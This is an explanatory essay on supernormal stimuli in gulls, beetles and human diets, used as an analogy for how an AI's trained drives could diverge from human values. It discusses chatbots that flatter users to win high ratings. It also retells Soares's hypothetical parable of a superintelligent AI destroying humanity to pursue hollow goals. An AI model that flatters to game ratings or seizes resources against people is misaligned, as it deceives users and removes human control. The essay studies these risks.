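# Supernormal stimuli and human proxy drives as a model for how AI drives might diverge from human values

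## Supernormal stimuli in animals and the argument drawn from them about AI

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous with his work on gulls in the 1940s and 1950s, which showed that newly hatched herring gull chicks peck more at a striped red rod than at a model of their parent's head. Biologists have since found similar responses in fish, frogs, butterflies and many other birds. Popular writers applied the concept to people, usually citing sweets, pornography and video games. Some writers on AI risk, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now use those human cases as a model of how an AI's motivations could diverge from human values.

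In this model, a *target* is whatever a selection or training process rewards, which for a gull chick is getting fed. A newly hatched chick cannot detect nutrition, so it responds to a *cue*, a detectable feature such as a red patch that usually accompanies the target. A motivation aimed at the cue is a *proxy drive*. Anything that supplies the cue without the target is a *substitute*. *Corrective feedback* is any process that weakens the response to a substitute, such as satiety, boredom, learning, or further selection over thousands of generations.

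### The herring gull chick

An adult herring gull has a red patch on its yellow lower bill. When a chick pecks at the patch, the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, described an early test by the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe, who offered chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the patch painted yellow to match the rest of the bill. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Two incubator chicks that had never seen a parent pecked 115 and 32 times, respectively. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles.

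Tinbergen's explanation was that innate behaviour responds to only a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignores the rest even when the animal's senses register it. An object with those features can therefore trigger the behaviour even if it lacks most of the others. Male sticklebacks holding a territory attacked crude models with a red underside much more intensely than models without red, and an accurate fish shape made little difference. A territorial English robin attacks a bare tuft of red breast feathers but leaves alone a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

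Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck followed up the gull observations with a systematic study, published in 1950. They held model gull heads in front of newly hatched chicks, changed one feature at a time and counted the pecks. Changing the shape of the head, or removing it, made no difference to herring gull chicks. A bill longer and thinner than any parent's drew more pecks than a normal one. The most effective object they found hardly looked like a gull. It was a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip.

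The textbook account simplifies Tinbergen's gull work. In 1947 he showed chicks models with patches of different colours, and in his original data the black patch drew more pecks than the red one. He had shown the red model much more often than the others, and he thought the chicks had grown used to it. He then compared red and black again, showing each equally often, found that red drew more pecks, and used the result to correct the original figures. According to a 2009 report for *Nature* by the journalist John Whitfield, which Talpa reposts in *The red spot*, Tinbergen was open about the correction at first, but by his books of 1951 and 1953 he had stopped mentioning it and presented the adjusted result as if it came from unmodified data.

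ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, made replicas of the models and ran the experiment both ways. When they showed the red model more often than the rest, it again failed to come first, and the chicks' interest in it declined disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, red won and the ranking of the other colours stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed correctly about an experiment he never did. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) wondered whether the episode amounted to more than an interesting footnote, and as far as red is concerned it probably does not. But the replication settles only the colour of the patch. The rod was a separate experiment and needed a retest of its own.

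Ross-Smith (2009) noted in her doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, that Tinbergen and Perdeck had never assessed the supernormal response statistically. She did so with a close relative of the herring gull, showing 31 incubator-hatched chicks three objects for 30 seconds each. The chicks pecked the banded rod an average of 21.7 times, a flat model of the parent's head in profile 17.1 times, and a model of the head seen from below 16.2 times. The effect is real but modest, since chicks pecked readily at the model heads and the rod drew only about 27 percent more pecks than the head in profile.

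In a second experiment, she tested the rod's features separately by changing one at a time on a plain model head. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. Thinning its bill gave 10.5, lengthening the bill 11.1, turning it red 13.9, and adding three white stripes 17.1. The complete rod drew 20.9. The four separate gains sum to about 11 pecks, and the rod that combines them gained 10.5, so the chick's response is close to additive across features. The stripes produced most of the combined gain, even though no large white-headed gull has a white stripe on its bill.

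In a companion experiment, however, most of the models already had three of the rod's four special features, and the chicks pecked so much overall that the plain head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference well within chance. Ross-Smith suggests that a run of highly attractive objects had raised the general level of pecking. Whether a stimulus appears supernormal therefore depends partly on what else the animal has just seen.

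Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed that chicks prefer the striped rod because a hatchling crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the bill looks narrow and the patch looks like a thin red line. Ross-Smith built her from-below model to test this, and chicks responded to it no more strongly than to the profile model. She leans toward the explanation that the rod resembles food. Young chicks eat reddish, segmented prey such as ragworms, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks gave their peeping calls at model heads but stayed relatively quiet while pecking vigorously at rods. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works.

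This uncertainty affects the analogy between the gull chick and AI. The standard account treats the rod as an exaggerated parent, which assumes an answer to what the chick's response is for, and ornithologists have not settled that question. If the food explanation is right, the rod is a very effective imitation of a worm, and the drive, the cue and the substitute all need to be described differently.

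The result also does not always extend to other gulls. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), used Tinbergen and Perdeck's method on laughing gulls and found that a long, thin bill drew 20.7 pecks a minute, compared with 26.8 for a normal one. The difference was not statistically significant with only nine chicks, but the long bill showed no supernormal advantage.

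Learning also affects what chicks peck at. Among chicks that had spent time with their parents, Ross-Smith found that the heavier (and so presumably older) ones pecked more at real heads and less at flat cardboard. Among incubator chicks that had never met a parent, pecking at the rod increased over the first two days of life, probably because their coordination improved. Contact with a real gull seems to provide the corrective feedback, and the response to the substitute does not fade without it.

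### Eggs, bottles and cuckoos

Incubating birds are the other classic example. Tinbergen reported that gulls will sit on almost any rounded object, within very wide limits of size and colour. His pupil Gerard Baerends studied this further in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about two hundred dummy eggs and made others that were glass, square or gigantic, then he and his students swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. Herring gulls preferred eggs larger than their own. Ross-Smith lists oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the other species with supernormal preferences for particular egg sizes or colours. Textbooks usually illustrate the effect with an oystercatcher struggling to brood a dummy egg too big for it to cover. In the wild the preference does the bird almost no harm,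 because no oystercatcher lays such an egg.

Experimenters designed those eggs, but a supernormal stimulus can also arise by accident. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to copulate with discarded brown beer bottles ("stubbies") by the roadside in Western Australia. The female is large, brown and pitted, and the glass was brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as her wing covers do. Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles, and within half an hour two of them had attracted males. The beetles stayed until someone pulled them off, and one persisted while ants bit at his genitals. A wine bottle of a different brown drew no interest. The report covers only six beetles, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens or how much it harms the species. But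 it does show that neither contact with the bottle nor, in one case, being eaten made these males stop.

Ross-Smith also mentions a natural example, the common cuckoo, whose chicks have large, colourful gapes and intense begging calls that stimulate host parents more than the begging of their own young. Natural selection produced this stimulus, since cuckoos that exploited the hosts' response better left more descendants. Selection can also keep strengthening it, whereas a beer bottle's attractiveness is due to chance.

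Parent gulls, by contrast, have not evolved striped bills, even though stripes would make their chicks peck more. Ross-Smith suggests this is because rapid pecking uses up a chick's energy, and because a chick transfixed by the bill might be slow to turn to the food. A parent gains only if the chick eats, so it gains nothing from a bill the chick can't resist, but this constraint does not apply to the cuckoo.

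### Why an exaggerated cue can win

Psychologists found a related effect, called peak shift, in learned behaviour. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres and withheld the reward at a slightly longer wavelength. Afterwards the pigeons pecked most at around 540 nanometres, a colour for which they had never been rewarded. The peak of their response had moved past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one.

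The traditional explanation is that training leaves a hump of excitation centred on the rewarded cue and a smaller hump of inhibition centred on the unrewarded one, and that the animal's response is the difference between them. An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Let *x* be the strength of some cue, and suppose that strength 5 brought a reward and strength 3 did not:

response(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 5)²/8) − 0.6 · exp(−(*x* − 3)²/8)

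At the rewarded value, 5, excitation is 1 and inhibition is about 0.36, leaving a response of about 0.64. Just above 5, excitation falls slowly while inhibition falls quickly, so the response rises, peaking at about 0.70 near 5.7. Beyond that, excitation falls faster than inhibition, and the response drops to roughly 0.53 by 7.

A learner could instead fit a straight line to the same experience and score each option by its cue strength alone. It would handle the training cases equally well, because it would rank 5 above 3.

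| Cue strength | Peaked response | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (unrewarded) | 0.01 | 3 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 0.64 | 5 |
| 5.7 | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 10 |

When the strongest cue available is 5, both learners pick the rewarded cue, so their choices don't distinguish them. When they can choose any strength up to 6, both pick an exaggerated cue, the first choosing 5.7 and the second 6. When the range extends to 100, the first still picks 5.7, while the second picks 100. How far a drive drifts from what training rewarded therefore depends on how the response generalizes beyond the training cases and on what options exist, neither of which can be determined from the training record.

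Real gull chicks seem to be a mixture. Within a single feature their response has a peak: when Ross-Smith varied the width of the rod, pecks rose from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at 12. Making the rod ever fatter gets an experimenter nowhere. Across features, though, the additive result described above looks much more like the linear scorer, and the rod wins by stacking up attractions that no actual parent combines. (Ross-Smith suspects that even this has a ceiling: in the companion experiment a long, red, striped bill of normal thickness drew 22.3 pecks, no fewer than the complete rod.)

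Peak shift explains the oversized egg better than the rod. It accounts for an animal preferring more of something it already responds to, but it does not easily explain a response to a wholly new feature such as white stripes. It is also, strictly, a theory of learning, and a chick that hatched an hour ago has learned nothing. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers treat learned peak shift and innate supernormality as essentially the same thing. On that view, natural selection takes the place of training, and the unrewarded cues are those that disadvantaged the animal's ancestors when they responded to them.

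Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak tested the evolutionary version of this idea in a 1993 simulation. They represented females as small artificial neural networks, each with a grid of input cells as its retina. Over many generations, they selected the networks that responded to images of males of their own species and not to other images. They then showed the surviving networks altered images that had not been used in the selection. The networks often responded more strongly to exaggerated males than to the ones they had evolved to recognize. When Enquist and Arak let the male pattern evolve too, it drifted toward the exaggerated form, although the exaggeration did not indicate the male's quality. The preference was an unrewarded by-product of learning to tell one class of image from another, and it showed only when the networks were given images that triggered it.

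This simulation is the animal-behaviour result closest to machine learning. It shows that a network shaped by selection can have unrewarded preferences for things outside its experience. But the networks were tiny, the images were crude, and the choice of what the networks had to reject affects the direction of the bias. We can't infer from the simulation how large such preferences would be in a network with billions of parameters and a vast range of training examples.

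### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky brought superstimuli into writing about rationality and AI with two blog posts in 2007. In "Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization" he described a candy bar as a superstimulus, with more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the environment where human taste evolved, and pointed out that the market pays whoever makes a stronger one. "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" gave the underlying theory, which is that organisms carry out the behaviours that worked for their ancestors and do not calculate what would leave the most descendants now. Someone who eats the candy bar is not mistaken about calories or genes, because the person never wanted either. Explaining what a drive evolved for will therefore not, by itself, change the drive.

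Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to AI in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their opening example is the squirrel, which hoards nuts because it has an urge to. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring might do better, but it would need concepts of winter and breeding, and its ancestors had to survive winters before any of them had a brain capable of such concepts. A crude urge was easier to evolve. Beavers likewise plug holes in response to the sound of running water, and ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to improve its score, will also produce whatever mechanism most easily leads to useful behaviour.

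Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Training instils drives toward cues, because a drive toward a cue is easier to produce than a drive toward the target itself.
2. In training conditions the cue and the target go together, so the drive leads to the right behaviour and looks correct.
3. Greater capability brings new options, including ones that nobody could have produced during training.
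4. Among those options, the one that best satisfies the drive lacks what humans value.

If all four premises hold, an AI that is capable enough and free to act on its drives ends up pursuing things that people would find worthless. The second and fourth premises together describe *shallow value overlap*, in which an AI's drive resembles a human value in ordinary circumstances but favours different things when more options are available.

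The animal evidence supports the first two of these premises rather well, at least for evolved creatures, and the others less well. A chick that pecks at a red patch gets fed in every nest it would naturally hatch in, and nothing in its ordinary life would reveal that it would peck more at the rod. Whether the same holds for trained networks depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection, which critics of the analogy dispute.

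The third premise has no counterpart in the gull and beetle cases. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an agent that invents its own options and searches through them for the best. The gull chicks and beetles did not make the rods and bottles they responded to. An animal encounters a substitute when a scientist, a brewer or a parasite introduces one, and otherwise has only the options its ancestors had. Humans are the nearest precedent because they create their own supernormal stimuli, so the argument relies heavily on the human cases.

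Most of the disagreement ought to be about the fourth premise. Exaggeration alone does not establish it, because an agent whose drive has a peaked response would stop at 5.7 however many options it had, and 5.7 may be close enough to 5 that nobody minds. But the premise has a second support, which seems stronger and does not depend on exaggeration. A herring gull chick responds to a bill whether or not there is a head behind it, and a robin responds to feathers whether or not they are attached to a bird. An agent searching for the best option has no reason to preserve a feature its drive does not respond to, and will give it up whenever that allows more of something the drive does respond to. In the worked example, food is such a feature, because it does not appear in the formula. For any given AI, then, how extreme its drives are matters less than which of the things people care about they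 leave out.

The example Yudkowsky and Soares use, chatbots that flatter their users, also leaves a gap in the argument. They suggest that training left these systems with something like a basic impulse to flatter. But if human raters gave flattering answers high marks, then high marks were the target and flattery achieved it. The problem in that case is that the reward didn't match what the developers intended, and natural selection has no parallel to this because it has no intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares do distinguish this problem from that of a drive that differs from its target. They say that even a purely strategic AI with no shallow instincts would face training data that fits "be helpful" and "get called helpful" equally well. The gull and the squirrel illustrate only the second problem.

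### What "hollow" means, and by whose standard

The most vivid version of the conclusion is a parable Soares told in 2023. An AI that began as a text predictor becomes superintelligent, destroys humanity and the biosphere for fuel, and spreads through the galaxies, building puppet shows. Vaguely human puppets perform dances with strange, exaggerated properties that satisfy abstract drives the AI picked up in training. No two of their utterances are alike. Nobody watches the shows, because the AI never had feelings and had itself taken apart long ago, since keeping itself around to enjoy them was not the most efficient way to get more of them.

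That last detail is a response to the hope that an AI's values would at least be complicated. This future is complex and keeps the outward movements of human life, but it contains no one for whom life is going well. The shows are *hollow* in the sense that they satisfy a drive but lack what makes the drive's usual object, presumably the company and conversation of people, worth having.

Soares would count a future full of alien minds having alien kinds of fun as a win, even if he could hardly understand the fun, so his objection is not that the AI has unfamiliar tastes. His parable illustrates what it would be like for the fourth premise to be true, but it gives no independent reason to believe that premise. He says openly that he is stating his position rather than arguing for it.

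The shows are hollow by his standard, and probably by that of nearly everyone who reads the story, but not by the AI's. In the parable, its many drives come into balance with each other and settle on the shows, so the AI got what it wanted and has no suppressed better self that would have chosen differently.

Failures of this kind can count as losses by at least three standards, and it is easy to switch between them when discussing examples. The first is whether the behaviour achieves what the process selected or trained for. A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle fails by this standard because it produces no offspring. Couples who use contraception also fail by it, though few of them mind. The second is *reflective endorsement*, which means that those who have the drive approve of it after informed thought. A person who finishes a tub of ice cream most evenings and wishes they did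 not has suffered a loss by this standard, whether or not the habit reduces their reproductive success. The third is the judgement of an outsider who neither ran the process nor has the drive, and who may find the result worthless even when those with the drive are entirely content.

The human examples are intuitively persuasive largely because people know the pull of junk food and the regret of feeling tricked by it. The argument about AI does not depend on AIs feeling regret, or imply that they would. Its conclusion rests on humans judging the AI's drives from outside, which is a good standard for humans to use about their own future. But regret is one of the main ways people correct themselves, and an AI that endorsed its pursuit of supernormal stimuli would not have that reason to stop. The human cases may therefore make the prospect look milder than the argument implies.

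Yudkowsky and Soares are glad that evolution failed. Love, friendship and the sense of beauty are by-products of selection for something else, and the two writers see no obligation to give them up in order to have more descendants. In their analogy, humans building AI are in the position of natural selection, and the AI is in the position of humans. They worry that an AI might be as attached to its by-products as people are to theirs.

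### Five questions for each case

The cases differ so much in what failed and who minded that it helps to ask the same questions about each one. The answers vary even among the animal cases.

1. *What was the target?* For the beetle, offspring. For the gull chick, food, though by which route is still unclear: the red rod may stand in for a parent's bill or for a worm.
2. *What is the cue?* Usually several features at once. The chick's response to redness and stripes adds up, and it pays no attention to the head.
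3. *Who made the substitute?* Tinbergen and Baerends made theirs deliberately, to find out what birds respond to. The beer bottle was an accident. Selection shaped the cuckoo chick to exploit its hosts, and only a maker of that sort, with something to gain from the response, has a reason to keep strengthening the cue.
4. *What corrects the response?* Experience of real parents does so for gull chicks, and quickly. The male beetle seems to have had nothing that worked within his own lifetime, which leaves selection on later generations.
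5. *Do those who have the drive endorse the result?* Nobody can put this to a beetle. People can answer it, and they answer it differently for sugar, sex and art.

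## Sweet taste, artificial sweeteners and ice cream

Writers who make the argument about AI often start with food. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a liking for fatty food led people to eat healthily until they had the technology to make fast food, Oreos and Doritos. The evidence is also best for food, because physiologists can study the parts of the drive separately in mice, and nutritionists can keep volunteers on a ward and weigh what they leave on their plates.

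### Why selection settled on taste

Yudkowsky and Soares ask in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* why people can't taste how nourishing a food is, based on everything they know about it. They answer, as they do for the squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, that the crude version was easier to evolve. For an animal to want nutritious food as such, its genes would have to build a concept of health, supply knowledge of which sensory qualities go with healthy food, and connect that knowledge to what the animal wants. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was much simpler, and it got the animal fed in the environment where it evolved.

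The desire for sweetness is two steps away from reproduction, which is what selection rewarded. Reproduction depended on nutrition, and nutrition went along with sweetness. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the foods people now find tastiest are actively unhealthy, and that someone who ate nothing else would have a harder time finding a mate and having children.

This account explains where the drive started and doesn't rule out later influences. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against a craving. But people acquired that knowledge late, and it had to compete with a reward that was already in place.

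Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that tastes sweet but provides no usable calories. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as listing sucralose and ice cream among the things people like that nobody could easily have predicted from human evolution. If an animal's drive were for sweetness alone, sucralose should satisfy it as well as sugar does, and should continue to do so.

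### What the gut adds

Mice can learn to prefer sugar even when they cannot taste its sweetness. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice lacking *Trpm5*, a gene the tongue needs to signal sweetness. These mice learned to prefer the side of the cage where they had drunk sucrose, or table sugar. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, produced no such preference. Sucrose also raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, in animals that could not taste it. People may respond similarly. *Intravascular Food Reward* cites a brain-imaging study that gave volunteers sucrose and sucralose at matched sweetness, in which only the sucrose activated dopamine areas of the midbrain.

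Mice with a normal sense of taste show the effect too, after some experience. In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave them a choice between solutions of glucose and acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but after 48 hours they strongly preferred the glucose. Tan and colleagues traced the change to neurons that carry signals from the gut through the vagus nerve to the brainstem and respond to sugar but not to artificial sweeteners. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) identified a type of cell in the gut lining that responds differently to sugar and artificial sweeteners.

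Researchers can remove the learned preference for sugar without removing the liking for sweetness. When Tan's group silenced the pathway, the mice no longer learned to prefer sugar, but the review *Sweet Taste Is Complex* points out that they were still innately attracted to sweet things. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar result from an experiment deeper in the brain. Normal mice choosing between sucrose and sucralose had a preference ratio for sucrose of about 80 percent. In mice without these hypothalamic neurons, the ratio was about 40 percent, although they still preferred either sweet liquid to water.

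A mouse therefore has at least two drives, rather than the one that the usual account assumes. It likes sweetness from the first lick, and over a day or two it learns which sweet things are followed by sugar in the gut. This learning acts as corrective feedback on the initial liking and lets the mouse tell sugar from an artificial sweetener, which the usual account implies it couldn't do.

But the gut signal is only a cue, and chemists can imitate it too. The gut's sugar transporters recognize methyl-glucopyranoside (MDG), a molecule the body cannot burn. In Tan's bottle tests, the mice came to prefer MDG to acesulfame K, much as they had preferred glucose. The opposite error occurs with fructose, which contains as much energy as glucose. According to the review *Dietary sugars*, mice without *Trpm5* learned to prefer glucose solutions but not fructose ones. So the sensor responds to a particular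 kind of molecule, which usually supplies energy.

The body seems to have another check after the gut sensor. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* describes mice that received glucose or MDG directly into the stomach, each paired with a flavour. They much preferred the flavour paired with glucose. Glucose infused into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver raised dopamine in the brain, and MDG did not. Each successive check responds to something closer to usable energy, so it is harder to trigger with a substitute that doesn't provide that energy.

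Researchers still dispute how the signal reaches the brain. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. These results don't cast doubt on the learning itself.

Taste matters as well as the gut. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, researchers gave mice a high-fat diet and then offered a chocolate ball as well. Normal mice went from eating 16 kilocalories a day to 18, half of which came from the chocolate. Mice without *Trpm5* ate 13 kilocalories a day with or without the chocolate, and only 3 came from the chocolate when it was offered. The pleasure of the taste seems to have made the normal mice eat more than usual. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler,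 McCutcheon and Cao, 2012) found that sweetness without calories was enough to make mice prefer a solution and drink more of it, though it reinforced their behaviour much less than sugar did.

All this counts against the simplest version of the AI argument, in which a drive attaches to one surface feature and nothing checks it. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to add checks, and it added several. But these checks favour sugar over sucralose, and a sugary drink passes all of them because it delivers glucose. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* shows that fat has its own gut pathway in mice, so ice cream passes for both its sugar and its fat. People who eat ice cream get real energy, but in an environment where more of it no longer does them any good.

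The drive for sweetness fails in different ways with sucralose and sugar. Sucralose tastes sweet but provides no nutrition. Sugar does provide one part of nutrition, calories, but they have lost their value because they are no longer scarce. Even a perfectly accurate glucose sensor would not fix the problem with sugar.

It is also uncertain how far the mouse results apply to people. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that the mouse findings do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. Many adults drink diet cola for decades without going off it. Unlike mice, they know it has no calories and choose it partly for that reason. A sweet drink with no energy is a failure by the standard of what selection rewarded, but it may be exactly what the drinker wanted.

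### Eating past the point of fullness

In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested whether people eat different amounts of unprocessed and ultra-processed food when both diets offer the same amounts of sugar and fat. A difference would suggest that sweetness and fat alone don't explain overeating. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made largely from refined or modified ingredients, usually with additives such as emulsifiers and flavourings. Twenty adults lived on a ward for four weeks and spent two weeks on each diet, in random order. Staff served meals matched across the diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and the volunteers could eat as much or as little as they liked.

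Participants ate about 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and gained 0.9 kilograms on it. They lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, with almost none from protein.

Yet the volunteers rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, which counts against an explanation based on supernormal taste. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had far more calories per gram because the dietitians had made up for the missing fibre by adding it to drinks. Fullness builds slowly and depends partly on volume, so people can take in a lot of energy from fast, dense food before they feel full. If that is the explanation, the volunteers ate more because the corrective feedback that would normally have stopped them came too late, not because the food attracted them more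 strongly than ordinary food.

In a 2026 reanalysis of Hall's data, Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues found that people had eaten over 50 percent more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, because they filled up on fruit and vegetables and took less of the energy-rich dishes. The researchers suggest that people have some ability to seek out vitamins and minerals, which normally steers them toward bulky, low-calorie plants. Manufacturers now add vitamins to products such as pancakes and breakfast foods, so people can get the vitamins along with many calories. This is a conjecture from a trial designed to answer another question. If it is right, selection came closer to giving people a sense of nutrition than the taste-bud account allows, and fortified foods provide the cue that this sense responds to.

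Hall's trial was short and small, and a longer one had a milder result. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London reported on 55 adults who ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet at home for eight weeks each. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guidelines. People lost about 2 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 percent on the ultra-processed one. Processing still made a difference, but manufacturers that follow nutritional guidelines can evidently sell ultra-processed food that does not fatten people over two months.

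The Sweet Tooth trial, which researchers from Wageningen and Bournemouth universities first reported in 2025, found no support for the common worry that sweet food trains people to want ever sweeter food, or for the hope that eating less of it would cure the craving. The researchers supplied about half the diet of 180 adults for six months, giving one group mostly sweet items, another few, and the third a mixture. At the end, the groups had not diverged in how much they liked sweetness or in body weight, and afterwards people drifted back to their usual intake of sweet food. Herring gull chicks lose interest in cardboard heads once they have met real gulls, but these adults' liking for sweetness showed no comparable decline, whether they ate mostly sweet food or little of it.

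### How much of eating the substitutes have captured

Americans got about 55 percent of their calories from ultra-processed food between August 2021 and August 2023, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. For children and teenagers the figure was about 62 percent. Estimates for Italy are below 20 percent. The category includes supermarket wholemeal bread, so these figures overstate how much of the diet consists of substitutes in the strict sense, but burgers, sweet baked goods, savoury snacks and sugary drinks are among the largest American sources. Italians have the same taste buds as Americans, so the contrast suggests that cooking habits, prices and what shops sell strongly affect how far a substitute spreads.

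Satiety is the first limit on eating, and some of it begins in the mouth. *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* describes neurons in mice that respond while the animal licks something sweet, about as strongly to sucralose as to glucose. Sucralose put straight into the stomach had no effect on them. So the taste that draws an animal to food also helps to limit how much it eats at a sitting. Hall's volunteers show how easily a change in the food can lead people to eat more despite limits of this kind.

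Dieting is a more deliberate form of corrective feedback. It depends on people disapproving of their own eating, and most people who lose weight by dieting regain much of it within a few years.

Governments can act on sellers instead. Britain announced a tax on sugary soft drinks in 2016 and began collecting it in 2018. By early 2019, only about 15 percent of supermarket soft drinks had enough sugar to be taxed, compared with about half if earlier trends had continued. Manufacturers replaced much of the sugar with artificial sweeteners. The tax thus moved people from a substitute that supplies too much energy to one that supplies none, without changing their liking for sweetness.

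Appetite-reducing drugs act on the drive itself. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. In a 2021 trial with 1,961 adults, those taking it lost an average of 14.9 percent of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 percent for those on a placebo. In a follow-up, people who had stopped taking it regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year, so the drug reduces appetite without changing it permanently. In a late 2025 poll by the health-policy organization KFF, about one in eight American adults said they were taking a drug of this class, for weight loss, diabetes or another condition.

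People who take such a drug to lose weight use a fake fullness signal to reduce their appetite for real food, because they would rather want less of it. This is the strongest form of correction in any of the food cases, and it depends entirely on people not endorsing their appetite when they reflect on it.

### The alien and the bear fat

Yudkowsky also uses food to make a separate point, about prediction. For years he said of ice cream what he had said of the candy bar, that nothing in the ancestral environment had so much sugar, salt and fat together. A critic replied that this was false, because people had both honey and animal fat, and could have poured one over the other. The critic's figures are easy to extend to a few recipes, if honey counts as 82 percent sugar with no salt, and animal fat as pure fat with a trace of salt:

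| | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The last recipe beats ice cream on every count, even before anyone adds salt.

Yudkowsky conceded the point and said that the analogy still held, and perhaps meant more, but had become harder to explain. Selection in a world where rich food was scarce produced creatures whose favourite treat, ice cream, did not exist in that world. Ice cream lacks the micronutrients that used to accompany calories, and its appeal depends on details, such as being frozen, that match nothing obvious in the human past. He thought no simple method would have predicted it. He then used the mixture as his own illustration. In the 2025 book, aliens who have studied human evolution predict that people will grow up to enjoy raw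 bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but people actually fill their freezers with ice cream.

The table weakens the more alarming readings of the example. If liking rose steadily with sugar and fat, the honeyed fat would be the clear favorite. The critic also cited an experiment that adjusted ice cream to suit the people eating it, and it ended up at about 15 percent sugar and 15 percent fat. So people prefer a certain level and dislike anything far beyond it, just as gull chicks prefer rods of a certain width. Food companies that optimize for taste therefore won't end up selling pure sugar.

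Karel Talavera and colleagues reported in 2005 that the TRPM5 channel, which de Araujo's mice lacked, responds more strongly as it gets warmer. This is why melted ice cream tastes sickly. Chilling a dessert may let a cook add sugar that would otherwise be too much, while the gut still receives all of it. An alien could have worked this out by examining a tongue, but not from a list of scarce nutrients alone.

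Nobody in the original exchange had checked whether the aliens' recipe was bad. Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes buying a jar of bear fat, rendered for fear of parasites, and serving it with honey and salt flakes to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers. Galilei gave it 6 or 7 out of 10 and thought it suited an appetizer more than a dessert. Six guests rated both the dish and ice cream in a survey. Three gave ice cream the higher score, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a 10. Both foods averaged 8.5.

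This is a very weak test, as the blogger who ran it, aggliu, admitted. The guests had chosen to come and try bear fat, they were comparing a novelty in front of them with a memory, and the fancy salt and local honey may have made it taste better. Yudkowsky thought a treat that good would already be in supermarkets, so he guessed that some of his admirers were keen to prove him wrong. aggliu replied that nobody could get a steady supply of bear fat, but gave a product made from honeyed beef tallow better odds than the average food startup. About 90 percent of food startups fail in their first year.

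People also disagree about what the example would show if humans did like the mixture. A commenter on Signore Galilei's post thought the aliens would be reasonable to expect people to enjoy honeyed bear fat, and wrong only in expecting it to become a major treat. But much of the reason it did not become one is practical. People can herd cows but not bears. Cream is fat already dispersed in water, which makes it easier to digest in quantity than pure grease. Raw meat from a wild omnivore carries parasites. None of these facts is about what humans want, and an alien who knew about farming and digestion could have used them all in its prediction.

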